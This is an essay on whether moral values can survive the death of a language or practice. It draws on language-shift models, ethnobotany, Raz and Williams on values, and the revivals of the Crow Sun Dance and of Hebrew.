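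Most people in Galicia, in northwest Spain, speak both Galician and Castilian Spanish, but the original model doesn't include bilingual speakers. Mira's *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* adds them, along with a measure of how similar the two languages are. The measure runs from 0, when monolingual speakers of the two languages can't converse with each other, to 1, when the languages are the same. Galician and Castilian score 0.80. In this version, a Galician family can take up Castilian without giving up Galician. *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (2015) describes another extension in which a lower-status language can survive beside a higher-status one.

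Governments can also change the outcome. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) describes a version of the model in which the weaker language still dies unless someone intervenes when its speakers fall below a certain number. The effective measures are raising the language's status and giving children a monolingual education. Status matters so much because, in the formula, raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the share of speakers a language needs to survive from 79 percent to 50 percent.

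The equation has no term for what people can say in a language. A language could have the world's only word for some obligation and still lose speakers at the same rate as any other, unless people cared about that word enough to raise the language's status. The model is too crude to predict the fate of a particular language, but it shows how families can each make a sensible choice and together lose something most of them wanted to keep.

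### What medicinal plants can show

Researchers have found it easier to measure what people know about plants than what they value. The best-known study of this knowledge is a 2021 paper on medicinal plants by Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte. Its main finding is that about three-quarters of the medicinal uses of plants are known in only one language, often a threatened one. *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement* repeats this finding.

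*The forest of knowledge under global change* examines the Amazon in a similar way, using 76,390 reports of native plants from the published literature. Of these reports, 57 percent came from 156 Indigenous languages, and 56 percent of those languages are threatened. Counts like this depend on what fieldworkers wrote down. If an ethnobotanist interviewed healers in one village but nobody visited the next, where people spoke a different language, a remedy known in both would appear to belong to only one language. The study also assumes that when a language dies, the knowledge dies too, which it describes as the worst case.

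There is some direct evidence that indigenous languages and knowledge of local nature decline together. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* tested students on local birds and the traditional uses of plants, and their skill in their indigenous language closely predicted how much they knew. Most of the bird and plant names have no established translation into English or Tok Pisin, the country's lingua franca. But according to the study, people can lose such knowledge even when their language is healthy.

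Words may outlast the practices they belong to. *Nine Centuries, Seven Words* describes villages in southern Italy where people first stopped gathering the plants, and then the detailed know-how went. The names lasted longest, almost entirely among people over sixty. If values disappear in the same order, many moral words in endangered languages have already lost their practices, as accidie largely had by the time it reached the modern dictionary. Recording such a word would then preserve only the last remnant of the value.

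Even a perfect study of medicinal plants would be only indirect evidence about values. Whether a remedy works doesn't depend on what people call it. As long as the plant survives, a chemist can test it, and a healer can tell her Spanish-speaking grandson to boil the bark. No one could rediscover an obligation in a laboratory, so values may be harder to recover than remedies.

But people who speak unrelated languages often share values. The Crow and the Blackfoot, for example, both honored a man for touching an armed enemy. The three-quarters figure therefore can't be applied to values. There seems to be no comparable count for values, and it is hard to see how anyone would make one, since researchers would first have to agree on when two peoples hold the same value.

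### What translation keeps and drops

Māori is a living language, so its speakers can point out what a translation has missed. English writers have often translated the Māori word *utu* as "revenge", but it covers the return people owe for a gift or a feast as well as the return they seek for a killing or an insult. It is also now an everyday word for a price. "Reciprocity" covers both kinds of return, but gives little sense of why anyone would be ashamed to fall short.

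Much of that shame concerns *mana*, which is roughly a person's or group's authority and standing. People can inherit mana, gain more through their deeds, and lose it. "Prestige" leaves out the authority to act, and "authority" leaves out the ancestors from whom much mana comes. English speakers in New Zealand often use the word "mana" itself, just as earlier English writers borrowed *ennui*.

A paragraph of explanation can restore most of what a one-word translation drops, so losing a language doesn't automatically make its values unintelligible. It is much harder to write down how to judge new cases. Someone who has read a good definition of *utu* may still not know how large a return is enough, or when a very generous one starts to look like a challenge. People learn this by making judgments in front of others who know more, as we would expect from Cora Diamond's account of concepts.

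Some values also require people to speak in a particular way. Ken Hale, who edited the 1992 collection, studied the Lardil people of Mornington Island in northern Australia. Men there learned a special vocabulary called Damin at an advanced stage of their initiation. They kept the grammar of ordinary Lardil but replaced every word with a Damin one. Damin had fewer than 200 words, but they were so general that speakers could still express almost anything. Two of them replaced nineteen Lardil pronouns.

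Even Damin's tiny vocabulary preserved a social judgment about marriage. It had five kinship terms, although Hale thought four would have been more logical. Four terms would have grouped the cousins Lardil custom preferred as spouses with those who were only the alternative.

An initiated man owed a ritual debt to the people who had taken part in his initiation. Until he repaid it, he and they had to speak Damin with one another instead of ordinary Lardil, so speaking Damin was part of honoring the debt. The mission that ran the island banned initiation early in the twentieth century, and the last fluent user of Damin died some years before Hale wrote. A Lardil man today can understand the debt from Hale's description, but he can't honor it in the old way, because there is no initiation to create it and nobody who could answer him in Damin.

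That is a case of practical impossibility. Recordings of Damin survive, and Hale thought it would be exciting if people used them to start a new tradition, but he considered the setting of the old one irrecoverable. Damin is weaker evidence that losing a language destroys a value, since people still spoke Lardil when Damin was disappearing. The vocabulary was lost because initiation was banned.

Languages also preserve value judgments that many people would be glad to lose. *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* (Davis, 2026), a survey by a writer who says he is not an expert, includes a passage from Krishnan about pronouns that carry gender hierarchies and honorifics that perpetuate caste distinctions. A speaker who moves from such a language to English, which has a single "you", no longer has to rank the person he is addressing every time he speaks. Translation into English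 loses part of the meaning, but some of the people whom the old forms ranked lowest may have been the first to stop using them.

### Why the argument does not need Whorf

People who mourn dying languages sometimes claim that each one contains its own view of the world, an idea associated with the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. Davis quotes a strong version from Romaine, who regrets that some Hawaiian speakers call sulfur *sulufura*, a word adapted from English. The older term, *kūkae pele*, means the excrement of Pele, the volcano goddess. Romaine thinks this term and others in its family present people as relatives of the land and the spirits.

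Davis asks whether this amounts to a different view of the world or to colorful myths that people could tell just as well in English. He notes that scholars long ago discredited Whorf's specific claims that Native American languages express a radically different idea of time. Experiments do support a weaker version of Whorf's view, but the effects are small. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue. Russian speakers matching colored squares were an average of 124 milliseconds faster when the squares fell on different sides of that line, a difference that is unlikely to affect anyone's moral outlook.

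Values can disappear with a language even if language has no deep effect on thought. The people who correct a learner's use of a thick concept usually do so in the language the community shares. Suppose a Māori grandmother sees her grandson repay a gift and thinks he has repaid it badly. If she speaks only Māori and he speaks only English, she can't explain why. He is capable of understanding *utu*, but he has lost one of the people who would have taught it to him.

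A value can survive language shift for the same reason. If the grandmother also speaks English, she can correct him in English, using the word "utu" or a longer description. The risk is greatest when the shift is so fast that the people who know the value best can hardly talk to the people who might inherit it.

### The dispute over preserving languages

Hale saw the death of languages as part of a wider loss of cultural and intellectual diversity. Some verse and songs depend so closely on a language's sounds and grammar that they could not exist without that language. He supported recording languages but thought it more important that communities remain able to use them, because living traditions change and produce new ones. Krauss asked why people should mourn Eyak, an Alaskan language that then had two elderly speakers, any less than the panda.

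The phonetician Peter Ladefoged, who had recorded many endangered languages himself, replied in the same journal with *Another view of endangered languages* (Ladefoged, 1992). He praised the linguists' work but objected that many responsible linguists disagreed with their views. He also thought those views would be out of place in some of the African countries where he had worked. Tanzania, for example, was trying to unite its people and regarded the spread of Swahili as a major force for unity.

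Ladefoged's other objection was about who has the right to decide. Speakers of Dahalo, a fast-disappearing Cushitic language, were choosing not to pass it on to their children. The Foundation for Endangered Languages recalls him saying that he was not entitled to question their judgment. A parent may reasonably care more about a child's job prospects than about a linguist's regret, and outsiders who want the language to survive seldom have to live with the consequences.

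The American linguist John McWhorter adds that a culture can outlast its language. The Crow provide some support for this, since they can still honor someone in English for counting coup. A language can also outlast part of its culture, as happened in northern Albania, where the means of ending a feud disappeared but the language survived. The death of a language is therefore not enough to show that its culture has died.

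McWhorter's point is about whole cultures and is less reassuring about particular values. A people can keep its name, food, music and loyalties after changing languages and still lose the ability to say whether someone has repaid a gift properly. Whether that happens depends on how much of the old moral talk people carry into the new language. Researchers could study this by asking bilingual grandparents and their grandchildren to judge the same cases.

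Ladefoged's appeal to choice is strong where speakers had a choice, but many did not. Davis mentions the English suppression of Irish and Welsh and the suppression of Kurdish in Turkey. No Lardil man chose to end initiation. Even where nobody uses force, the Abrams and Strogatz model shows that a parent's decision depends on what other parents do. A Dahalo mother might want her language to survive and still see no point in teaching it to a child who will have nobody to speak it with. Her choice deserves respect, but it is poor evidence that she thinks the language worthless.

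Keeping a local language also doesn't have to mean giving up the national one. Bromham and her colleagues cite research showing that pupils who learn partly or wholly in their first language typically do better at school overall and become no less proficient in the national language. Laws that provide for bilingual education were not enough to reduce endangerment, though, and the team thinks such schooling needs commitment and people from the community who can bring the language into the classroom. With that kind of schooling, a child can learn Swahili for work and still understand a grandmother who speaks only Dahalo.

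## Whether a value can be understood after its practice has ended

A child who still speaks Dahalo can ask her grandmother what a word means, and her grandmother can correct her when she misuses it. After the last people who lived by a value have died, readers have only writings and recordings. Philosophers disagree about how much of the value those readers can understand.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz took an unusually hopeful view in *The Practice of Value* (Raz, 2001), arguing that some values need a practice to begin but can outlast it.

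### Raz on how values begin and persist

Raz's special social dependence thesis is that some values exist only if social practices sustain them or once sustained them. He mainly means cultural values, such as the excellence of an opera, a friendship or a legal system, which people can achieve only by knowing something about them and pursuing them. His general thesis is that most other values depend on practices indirectly, the exceptions being pure sensory pleasures and the beauty of nature. Freedom, for example, needs no sustaining practice, because people can be free without anyone realizing it, but it would have little point if there were nothing worthwhile to do with it.

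The thesis fits the arts well. Hardly anyone thinks operatic excellence existed before opera, and it would be odd to say that Joseph Haydn, who transformed the string quartet, discovered a form of excellence that everyone before him had overlooked.

A practice can sustain a value even if its participants understand the value poorly or mistake it for something else. Raz requires only that they act roughly as people who knew the value would act, and that they openly believe acting this way is worthwhile. The participants' recorded explanations may therefore be wrong, and records of what they did, praised and blamed can be better evidence.

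According to Raz, a value that depends on a practice cannot exist until the practice does, but it remains even if the practice dies out. People can still know it "even if exclusively from records", or forget it and rediscover it. He gives the example of Greek tragedy, where neither the plays nor their forms of excellence existed before the practices that produced them. Those practices disappeared long ago, but modern readers can still appreciate the plays' excellence.

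Raz insists that this is not relativism, because once a value exists it applies everywhere, including in societies that have never heard of it. He also denies that a practice makes something good merely because people engage in it. The practices that created friendship also created betrayal, and a later reader may conclude that a practice that has ended sustained nothing worth having.

On Raz's account, a forgotten value could go on existing, but only in a limited sense, because nobody could do anything about it. He says that values have no influence on the world unless someone recognizes them, and he compares a value that nobody can appreciate to a novel that nobody will ever read.

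Raz's argument also has an internal difficulty. He says that a value exists only if something could have it, and that cultural values need practices to make this possible. But on the Crow reservation nothing could count as a coup, which suggests that, by his argument, the value of a coup ceased to exist. Raz would probably reply that the practice only needs to have made coups possible in the past, since he thinks a defunct practice can explain a value's existence as well as a living one can. This protects his thesis, but "the value exists" then means little more than that it was a real form of excellence and still deserves the name.

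### Why tragedy is a favorable example

Few lost values have left as much evidence as those of Athenian tragedy. Athenian citizens sang and danced in the choruses of tragedies, which competed for prizes at a festival of the god Dionysus. Most of the music and all of the dancing are lost, but more than thirty complete plays survive. Readers can therefore examine excellent tragedies directly, whereas a coup was an event and survives only in someone's description. Readers also have Aristotle's *Poetics*, a treatise on what makes a tragedy good, written when he could still watch new ones. They also bring skills from other kinds of theater that people never stopped performing.

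Even with this much evidence, people who tried to restore the practice produced something else. In the late sixteenth century, a circle of scholars and musicians in Florence tried to recover the sung drama they believed the Greeks had performed, and their experiments led to the first operas. Raz uses both opera and tragedy as examples. The records were enough to inspire a great art form, but operatic excellence is a new value, because an opera would hardly have met an Athenian judge's standards for tragedy.

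Raz's account of innovation gives us reason to expect this. He says that new forms of the good take shape through repeated actions and interactions, and usually turn out rather different from the vision that inspired them.

### What understanding a value requires

In his third lecture, Raz distinguishes understanding from knowledge. John knows the bus timetable perfectly, but nobody would call him a good judge of bus journeys. Jane is a good judge of wine. She weighs many considerations that affect each other, and she may be able to explain any aspect of a particular choice, but she couldn't write down a procedure that would produce all her choices.

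Understanding a value, like Jane's judgment of wine, is mostly implicit, because it connects the value to related values and to a person's imagination, feelings and intentions. Short definitions leave this out. It is true that freedom is being allowed to act as one sees fit, but Raz thinks such formulas are useful only to people with enough background knowledge to read them correctly. He blames reliance on abstract formulas for one of the worst forms of fanaticism.

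Raz says that passing on implicit knowledge depends on personal contact, and that the understanding behind cultural values "requires a practice to be generated and transmitted". This makes him considerably less optimistic about records. If Jane died and left her tasting notes, a reader could learn which wines she chose and many of her reasons, but might still serve the wrong bottle with a dish she never mentioned.

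The lectures are consistent if knowing a value from records falls short of understanding it. A reader can know that the Athenians prized a certain kind of drama, what it contained and roughly why they admired it, yet be a poor judge of a newly discovered play. Raz doesn't say how far such knowledge falls short. He also says that values "need not ever be lost again, except accidentally", but accidental loss is the normal outcome for a value that people passed on only by word of mouth.

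Gaps in the evidence are harder to interpret because the practice itself may have left some questions open. Two readers may agree that imagination makes a novel better but disagree about how far it makes up for a clumsy plot. Raz thinks that in some disputes like this there is no hidden fact to discover, and both sides can be right, just as two pianists can play the same Schubert sonata very differently and equally well. Suppose the sources don't say whether a Crow warrior earned a coup by touching a sleeping enemy. The surviving record could look the same whether the Crow never settled the question, in which case there is nothing to find out, or every warrior knew the answer and nobody wrote it down.

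### The samurai and the Bronze Age chief

Raz's *The Practice of Value* (2005), the book version of the lectures, includes comments by Christine Korsgaard, Robert Pippin and Bernard Williams, whose comment is titled "Relativism, History, and the Existence of Values". Williams's most serious challenge to the idea of recovering a value comes from a distinction he drew earlier, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, between real and notional confrontations.

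A group faces a real confrontation between two outlooks if each is a real option for it. An outlook is a real option if the group already holds it or could go over to it, which means the group could live within it in its actual historical circumstances without losing touch with reality or relying on extensive self-deception. In a notional confrontation, people know about both outlooks, but at least one is not a real option for them. Williams's examples are the lives of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai. People can learn a great deal about either life, but they cannot live it now.

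An enthusiast in modern Osaka can train with a sword and study the old texts, but he can't serve a lord who holds land and commands other warriors, because no such lords exist. Williams accepted that reflecting on the lives of samurai might suggest ideas that are useful today. But he thought that even a small band of devotees could not reproduce those lives, and that trying to do so across a whole industrial society would rest on a huge illusion.

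Williams also concluded that people in a notional confrontation can still call the other outlook good or bad, but that there is little point in doing so because none of their decisions depends on it. He called this the relativism of distance and made an exception for justice. Heysse (2010), in *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices*, connects the exception with Williams's remark that some past societies used conceptions of justice themselves, so a modern critic isn't raising a question foreign to them.

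The samurai example makes the line between real and notional confrontations look more fixed than it is. Williams held that all confrontations between present-day cultures are real. Heysse points out that they are real because these cultures have to live together on the same shrinking planet, not because everyone could adopt everyone else's outlook. "Real" therefore covers both being able to take up an outlook and having to deal with people who hold it, and only the first matters for recovering a value.

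Changed circumstances can also make an outlook available again, as when blood feuds returned to northern Albania after 1991. Accidie never became unavailable in this way, since people can still join monasteries. Williams's examples are convincing because so many of the conditions for those lives have disappeared at once, but few lost values are such clear cases.

### How Raz can answer

In *The Practice of Value – Reply* (2007), Raz responds to his commentators by theme, and one theme is how social dependence relates to relativism. His lectures already suggest two answers to the example of the samurai.

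The first comes from Raz's pluralism. He argues that there are many genuine values and that some are incompatible, so no person or society can realize them all. A hermit can't also be a devoted father, but that is no evidence against the values of family life. Raz could say the same of a modern person's inability to live as a samurai.

Raz's second answer concerns how we judge things of different kinds. We judge Byzantine and Gothic churches by different standards, and features that make the first good would spoil the second. But when we conclude that both are good buildings, we mean it without qualification. Similarly, a reader could judge a samurai's loyalty by the standards of samurai life and find it admirable without planning to imitate it. Raz does not think the end of that way of life makes the judgment pointless.

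Heysse gives some support to this answer with an example from Arnold Burms. People admire the great painters of the past while knowing it would be silly to paint exactly as they did. Williams tended to dismiss comparable admiration in ethics, saying that people who tell admiring stories use other societies "as a source of emblems or aspirations". Some surely do, but a reader who has worked through the evidence, including the ugly parts, may admire an unrepeatable excellence without romanticizing it.

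The comparison with churches has a weakness. A church can be excellent of its kind without hurting anyone, but a samurai might be an excellent retainer whose duties included terrible cruelty. On Raz's view, the reader has to ask whether being a samurai was a good kind of life, and to answer with the best arguments and concepts available now, since the standards of the dead practice can't settle the question.

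Raz has the stronger argument about judgment, since people do learn from excellence they can't imitate. Williams is right about living by a value, since the man in Osaka can't find a lord to serve. Raz's thesis doesn't require that anyone could.

### Insiders and outsiders

The outsider described so far understands a value but can't live by it. Some philosophers have doubted whether an outsider can even understand it properly.

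In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), the philosopher John McDowell doubted, like Williams, that an outsider could learn a neutral description of a thick concept, ignore the approval or disapproval that goes with it, and still apply the concept correctly to new cases. Someone who misses the point of grouping the old cases together may see nothing they have in common, as with Cassian's sleepy and restless monks.

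If every thick concept had a neutral equivalent, this difficulty would disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* discusses one that the British philosopher Philippa Foot proposed for "rude". Foot argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offense by indicating lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. This definition leaves most of the difficulty in place, because a foreigner who didn't share or grasp the local attitude would still have to know what indicates lack of respect in that society before he could apply the word. He would need to know, for example, whether a guest should finish the food or leave some on the plate.

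Philosophers widely assume, however, that thick concepts have some necessary conditions that even an outsider can check. An act can't be selfish, for instance, unless the agent puts herself ahead of others in some way. Such conditions let outsiders rule cases out with confidence. Someone who has read only Linderman's list can say that a man who touched his own brother did not count coup, but would find it harder to establish that a doubtful case was a coup.

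McDowell's argument also doesn't show that people must share a value to understand it. He thought an outsider had to at least try to make sense of what insiders admired, which is possible without admiring it. For example, someone who rejects the sexual morality behind "lewd" usually knows what other people would call lewd, and can use the word in scare quotes or with a certain tone of voice.

A. W. Moore, who defended part of Williams's claim that reflection can destroy knowledge, distinguishes two ways of grasping a thick concept. A person with a disengaged grasp can recognize when the concept applies and understand what others mean by it. A person with an engaged grasp is also prepared to live by it. Moore's example is the Sabbath. A Jewish family that keeps the Sabbath has an engaged grasp of the concept. Their neighbor who isn't Jewish has a disengaged grasp if she knows exactly what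 breaks the Sabbath and why it matters to them, but still switches on her own lights on Friday night.

McDowell and Moore can therefore both be right. An outsider has to see the point of a concept to apply it to new cases, but she can see that point without treating it as a reason for her own conduct.

### What a historian has that an ethnographer can check

Ethnographers try to acquire a disengaged grasp. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz warned them against writing about witchcraft either as a witch would, confined to the believers' outlook, or as a geometer would, with no sense of what it was like to live with the beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Williams took the word "thick" from "thick description", a term Geertz had adapted from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thick description reports what people meant by an action as well as how their bodies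 moved. Queloz and Krishnan, in *Williams's Debt to Wittgenstein*, trace Williams's anthropological interest in thick concepts and the point of having them to Ludwig Wittgenstein.

Unlike a historian, the neighbor who knows about the Sabbath can ask the family about it. If she isn't sure whether they may use an elevator that stops at every floor, they will tell her, and perhaps argue about it in front of her. An ethnographer learns in the same way, by guessing how people will judge a new case and being corrected when she is wrong. A historian of a vanished community can also guess, but no member of the community is left to correct her.

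With a large enough archive, she can partly make up for this. Suppose a village council left several hundred rulings on whether men had kept their word. She could study half of them, predict the rest from the facts of each case, and see how often she was right. A high score would be good evidence that she had learned to apply the concept, but only to the kinds of dispute that came before the council. She would learn little about the ordinary cases on which everyone agreed. The method also needs far more cases than survive for most lost values.

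Williams did this kind of historical work himself. The philosopher Richard Moran singles out his study of Homer and Greek tragedy in *Shame and Necessity*. Williams argued there that Greek ideas of shame and responsibility are closer to modern ones than people suppose. He clearly thought that a vanished way of life could still be understood. But if he was right about the Greeks, we can understand their values partly because they were less foreign than they looked, and that may not be true of other vanished ways of life.

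### Berlin's use of Vico

Isaiah Berlin, whom Raz cites as a fellow pluralist, gave imagination a larger role than Raz or Williams did. He took the idea from Giambattista Vico (1668–1744), a Neapolitan scholar who held that people can fully understand only what they have made. Vico thought that people know nature only from outside, because God made it, but can hope to understand the languages, laws, myths and rituals of earlier people from within, because human beings made them.

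In *Vico and Herder* (1976) and several essays, Berlin described understanding a remote society's values as a distinct sort of knowledge. He thought it was closer to knowing what it is like to be poor or to belong to a nation than to knowing a fact, following a proof or having a skill. By an effort of imagination, a reader can see how a reasonable human being could live for the society's ideals, without adopting them and even while finding them repellent. Berlin thought this possible because human ends, though many, are limited in number. He also used this kind of understanding to distinguish pluralism from relativism. A pluralist agrees with a relativist that the Greeks' values differed from ours, but adds that we can understand how people could live for them.

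Vico himself was less confident than Berlin, writing that civilized people could understand the earliest humans only with great effort and could not imagine their state of mind at all. Berlin's version is more plausible for societies that left a literature than for those that left only pots and graves.

A vivid feeling of having entered another world is also poor evidence that one has. Captain Cook's sailors formed confident impressions of Polynesia, and a modern reader who shared them might find them just as convincing. Imagination is probably most useful for suggesting what the point of a concept was. The reader can then test whether that suggestion explains judgments she hadn't yet read.

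Berlin drew another conclusion from Vico that brings him close to Williams. Vico thought that only a violent society, ruled by proud and cruel men, could have produced the Homeric poems. People in gentler ages can deeply appreciate the *Iliad*, but they couldn't write another, and would have to give up a great deal to become people who could.

### What can survive on records alone

A value may exist without anyone knowing of it, and people may know of a value without being able to apply it well or live by it. Records help to different degrees with knowing a value, applying it and living by it.

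If Raz is right, the value's existence doesn't depend on records. An art's excellence would still be a real form of excellence even if every trace of the art had burned. But this also means that a lost value's continued existence is no comfort, since there may be no way to find it.

A value can be understood from records alone, provided they include its point as well as its name. Evagrius and Cassian wrote enough about accidie for readers with no monastic training to learn what it was and why monks feared it, which those readers could not have learned from the modern dictionary entry alone.

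Skill in applying a value survives only in part. A careful reader can judge cases that closely resemble the recorded ones, and can rule out many others. She will be less reliable about cases unlike those in the record, and with nobody to correct her, she may not notice her mistakes. If readers disagree, they can't appeal to a living practice to settle the matter. They may develop a new practice that settles it, but its answers would be partly their own.

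Records alone can't preserve the ability to live by a value, because that ability also depends on present circumstances. Some values depend on them much less than others. Someone who had read Evagrius could move to a remote hut tomorrow and begin keeping a cell, badly at first, without anyone's cooperation. To count coup, he would need an enemy who might kill him and companions who knew what touching that enemy meant. A reader of the Kanun could give his besa to a neighbor who had never heard of it, but the neighbor would take it for an ordinary promise.

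## What revivals of languages and ceremonies have brought back

Someone who becomes a hermit after reading Evagrius has nobody to tell him how well he is doing. When a whole community revives a ceremony or a language, other people can compare the result with the earlier form. Such revivals are therefore the best available test of whether people can recover a value, although participants usually want more than an accurate copy.

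### The old Sun Dance

Many tribes of the northern Plains held a Sun Dance, usually when their bands gathered for the summer buffalo hunt. They danced around a pole in a specially built lodge to renew the season and gain spiritual power. Daily Kos' *Indians 101 The Sun Dance among the Crow and Hidatsa* (2020) quotes Robert Lowie, who reported in 1915 that the Crow, by contrast, pledged the dance only when a mourner was especially eager to avenge a close relative killed by a hostile tribe. The mourner hoped for a vision that would help him do it. Three or four years could pass without a dance.

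Even the preparations imitated war. The Crow held four buffalo hunts, and the men who handed out the buffalo tongues to twenty warriors entered the camp like a returning war party. A woman known for her virtue struck the cottonwood tree that would become the pole, and accepting this role meant vowing not to remarry if her husband died. The supervisor owned a medicine bundle, a set of sacred objects. The anthropologist Fred Voget wrote that these bundles were "especially dedicated to killing the enemy".

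Only a few men danced, tethered to the lodge through piercings in the chest or shoulders. According to Little Big Horn College's *Pre-1875 Crow Sun Dance*, a war party usually went out within a year to inflict the same loss on the enemy who had caused it. The dance helped the living meet an obligation to the dead, as taking blood did under the Kanun, but it drew on the power of the whole tribe.

### Two dates for the end of the dance

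Voget, who knew the Crow from 1939 to 1975, dated the end of their old Sun Dance to 1875, according to *The Shoshoni-Crow Sun Dance*, Clemmer's (1985) review of Voget's book of the same name. But according to the caption to Roahen's *Dancers* (1941), a photograph in a Montana State University collection, there was no Sun Dance "from 1892 until 1941".

The earlier date, 1875, seems more reliable, because Voget studied the subject for decades and the caption is a single line that doesn't describe any dance in the 1880s or 1890s. Whoever wrote the caption may have been thinking of the rules the federal government issued in 1892 for punishing Indians who took part in such dances. Little Big Horn College also uses 1875, though it may have taken the date from Voget.

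The date of the last dance affects who could have helped with a revival. A man who had danced at twenty in 1892 would have been 69 in 1941, and could have corrected younger dancers. If the last dance was in 1875, a man who had danced in it at twenty would have been 86.

The date also affects how we explain the end of the dance. In 1875 the Crow were still fighting the Sioux, so they had many deaths to avenge, and the federal ban on the Sun Dance was some years away. Stafford (1971), in *Crow Culture Change*, dates the government's policy of suppressing Indian religions to 1870, so official pressure may have played a part. But the Crow kept up other rites that missionaries and officials opposed, according to the National Cowboy Museum's description of Voget's *The Shoshoni-Crow Sun Dance*. If Voget is right, the Crow gave up the dance while the wars that gave it its purpose were still going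 on, and it is unclear why.

In *Radical Hope*, Jonathan Lear writes that a people whose ceremonial dance has lost its point can keep dancing without knowing what the dance is for, give it a new purpose, or stop. The Crow stopped their Sun Dance, and about two generations later they took up a Sun Dance with a different purpose.

### The dance that came back

In 1934 the Indian Reorganization Act reversed federal policy and encouraged tribal societies. William Big Day, a Crow, became convinced of the value of the Sun Dance held by the Shoshone of Wind River, Wyoming, and promoted it among the Crow. In 1941 the Crow brought in the Shoshone leader John Truhujo (also spelled Trehero) to direct a Sun Dance on their reservation. The dancers named in the photograph's caption are mostly Crow but include Truhujo, several other Shoshone and a Bannock.

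Lowie's detailed study of the old Crow dance had been in print for 26 years by then. The Crow could have tried to rebuild their own ceremony from it, but they learned a neighbor's from people who were still performing it. The two dances differ in almost every respect that the sources describe:

| | Old Crow dance | Dance since 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Revenge for a relative killed by an enemy | Curing and preventing sickness, avoiding accidents and early death, good luck and wealth |
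| Dancers | A few men | More than 100 men and women |
| Ordeal | Piercing | Three or four days without food or water |
| Frequency | When a mourner asked for it | Every year |
| Organization | The whole tribe | A sponsor from one district, with a religious leader |

In the University of Idaho's *Big Horn Medicine Wheel*, Rodney Frey, an anthropologist who began working with the Crow in 1974, describes the new dance. The dancers have each vowed to give of themselves for a loved one in need. They blow eagle-bone whistles and charge the center pole, which holds a buffalo head and an eagle, then dance back to their places and charge again. They may receive a healing, or a visit from the buffalo or the eagle.

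A Crow warrior of 1860 would have recognized much of this. He knew about vows, visions and suffering in exchange for spiritual power, and he too would have danced for a relative. But his relative had been killed, and he danced to make the killer's people suffer for it, so he might have expected a war party to follow.

By the test used for accidie, the Crow did not recover the value that gave the old dance its purpose, which was revenge on an enemy tribe. People can still understand that value, thanks partly to Lowie, but the Crow have abandoned it and could hardly act on it anyway. The new dance does share the old one's value of sacrifice for one's kin, but the Crow may never have lost that. They had kept holding other ceremonies in the meantime, and the Shoshone dance gave them a new public way to express it.

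The Shoshone origin of the dance matters less than it might seem. The Crow and the Hidatsa had once been a single people, and the old Crow dance appears to have come from a Hidatsa ceremony. The Shoshone had probably taken up the Sun Dance from other Plains tribes early in the nineteenth century. Voget also found that the Crow were "not strict ritualists" and had never expected every performance to be the same.

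Voget thought native religion gave people a way to keep an Indian identity under pressure to adopt a white one. The old dance could not have served this purpose, because nobody in 1860 needed to dance to remain Crow. But Voget thought so many people accepted the new dance mainly because the Crow would use any means, Christian or tribal, that promised success, especially if a dream supported it. Clemmer objects that Voget neglected poverty and government control, which the anthropologist Joseph Jorgensen had made central to his account of Sun Dances on four reservations.

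The career of Thomas Yellowtail, who led the dance for about thirty years, supports Voget's account of Crow pragmatism. Yellowtail was also a devout Baptist, and his wife Susie, who danced beside him, was a registered nurse. They didn't bring the Bible into the lodge or the whistle into the church. Yellowtail received the authority to lead from Truhujo in person. In the Little Big Horn College's *The Shoshoni-Crow Sundance*, he talks about how he acquired the medicine, or spiritual power, he needed, which he couldn't have got from Lowie's book.

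A review of Lear's book, *Radical Hope* (2009), mentions that the Crow also lost their centuries-old Warrior Homecoming for a time and then made it relevant again. A homecoming may be easier to restore with its purpose intact, because Crow soldiers still come home from wars.

### Hebrew as a mother tongue

The revival of Hebrew is the most successful revival of any language, and is usually considered the only one in which a language with no native speakers became the mother tongue of a whole society. Jews had stopped raising their children in Hebrew by about 200 CE. For the next seventeen centuries they used it to pray, study, and write poems, letters and legal rulings. Jews from different countries sometimes spoke it to each other when they shared no other language.

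Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a Russian-born journalist, moved to Palestine in 1881 and raised his son to speak only Hebrew. Historians such as Benjamin Harshav give more credit for the revival of spoken Hebrew to the teachers in the farming settlements, who taught every subject in the language, and to the immigrants who chose to use it in their daily lives. In 1922 the British authorities made Hebrew an official language alongside English and Arabic. Millions of people now grow up speaking it.

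The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann argues that modern Hebrew is a new hybrid language, which he calls Israeli. Most of the revivalists had grown up with Yiddish, and people can't shed the habits of their first language by deciding to. In his view, they took most of their basic words and word forms from Hebrew, but their pronunciation, sentence patterns and shades of meaning came largely from Yiddish and other European languages. The everyday greeting *ma nishma*, literally "what is heard?", copies the Yiddish *vos hert zikh*. Zuckermann thinks any revival will produce a similar mixture, and that revivalists should accept this instead of trying to keep the language pure.

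His critics reply that languages routinely change through contact and keep their names. English absorbed a great many French words after the Norman Conquest and is still English. They also point out that modern speakers build verbs from Semitic roots, and that some features that look European are much older than Yiddish. The rabbis of late antiquity, for example, had moved away from the biblical verb system toward one with past, present and future tenses.

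The critics have the better case about the name, since there was never a single, fixed Hebrew to restore. But for recovering values, it matters more whether modern speakers understand the old texts, and Zuckermann gives examples where they don't. In Jeremiah, God calls Ephraim a *yeled sha'ashu'im*, a child he delights in. Zuckermann reports that most Israelis take the phrase to mean "playboy". Native speakers are less likely than foreigners to catch such a mistake, because they have no reason to look up words they think they already know.

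The same thing can happen to moral words. In the Hebrew version of *Duties of the Heart*, an eleventh-century guide to piety by Bahya ibn Paquda, *bitahon* is trust in God, the calm of someone who doesn't rely on his own strength. In Israel today it is the ordinary word for security, including military security. Someone who knew only the modern sense could badly misunderstand what Bahya recommends in his chapter on trust.

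In 1926 Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism who had moved to Jerusalem, warned of the opposite danger in a letter to the philosopher Franz Rosenzweig. He wrote that people were wrong to think they had made Hebrew secular. He thought they were using words full of religious meaning to talk about everyday things, and he expected that meaning to resurface one day, perhaps disastrously. If he was right, old values can return through a language even when the people who revived it don't want them.

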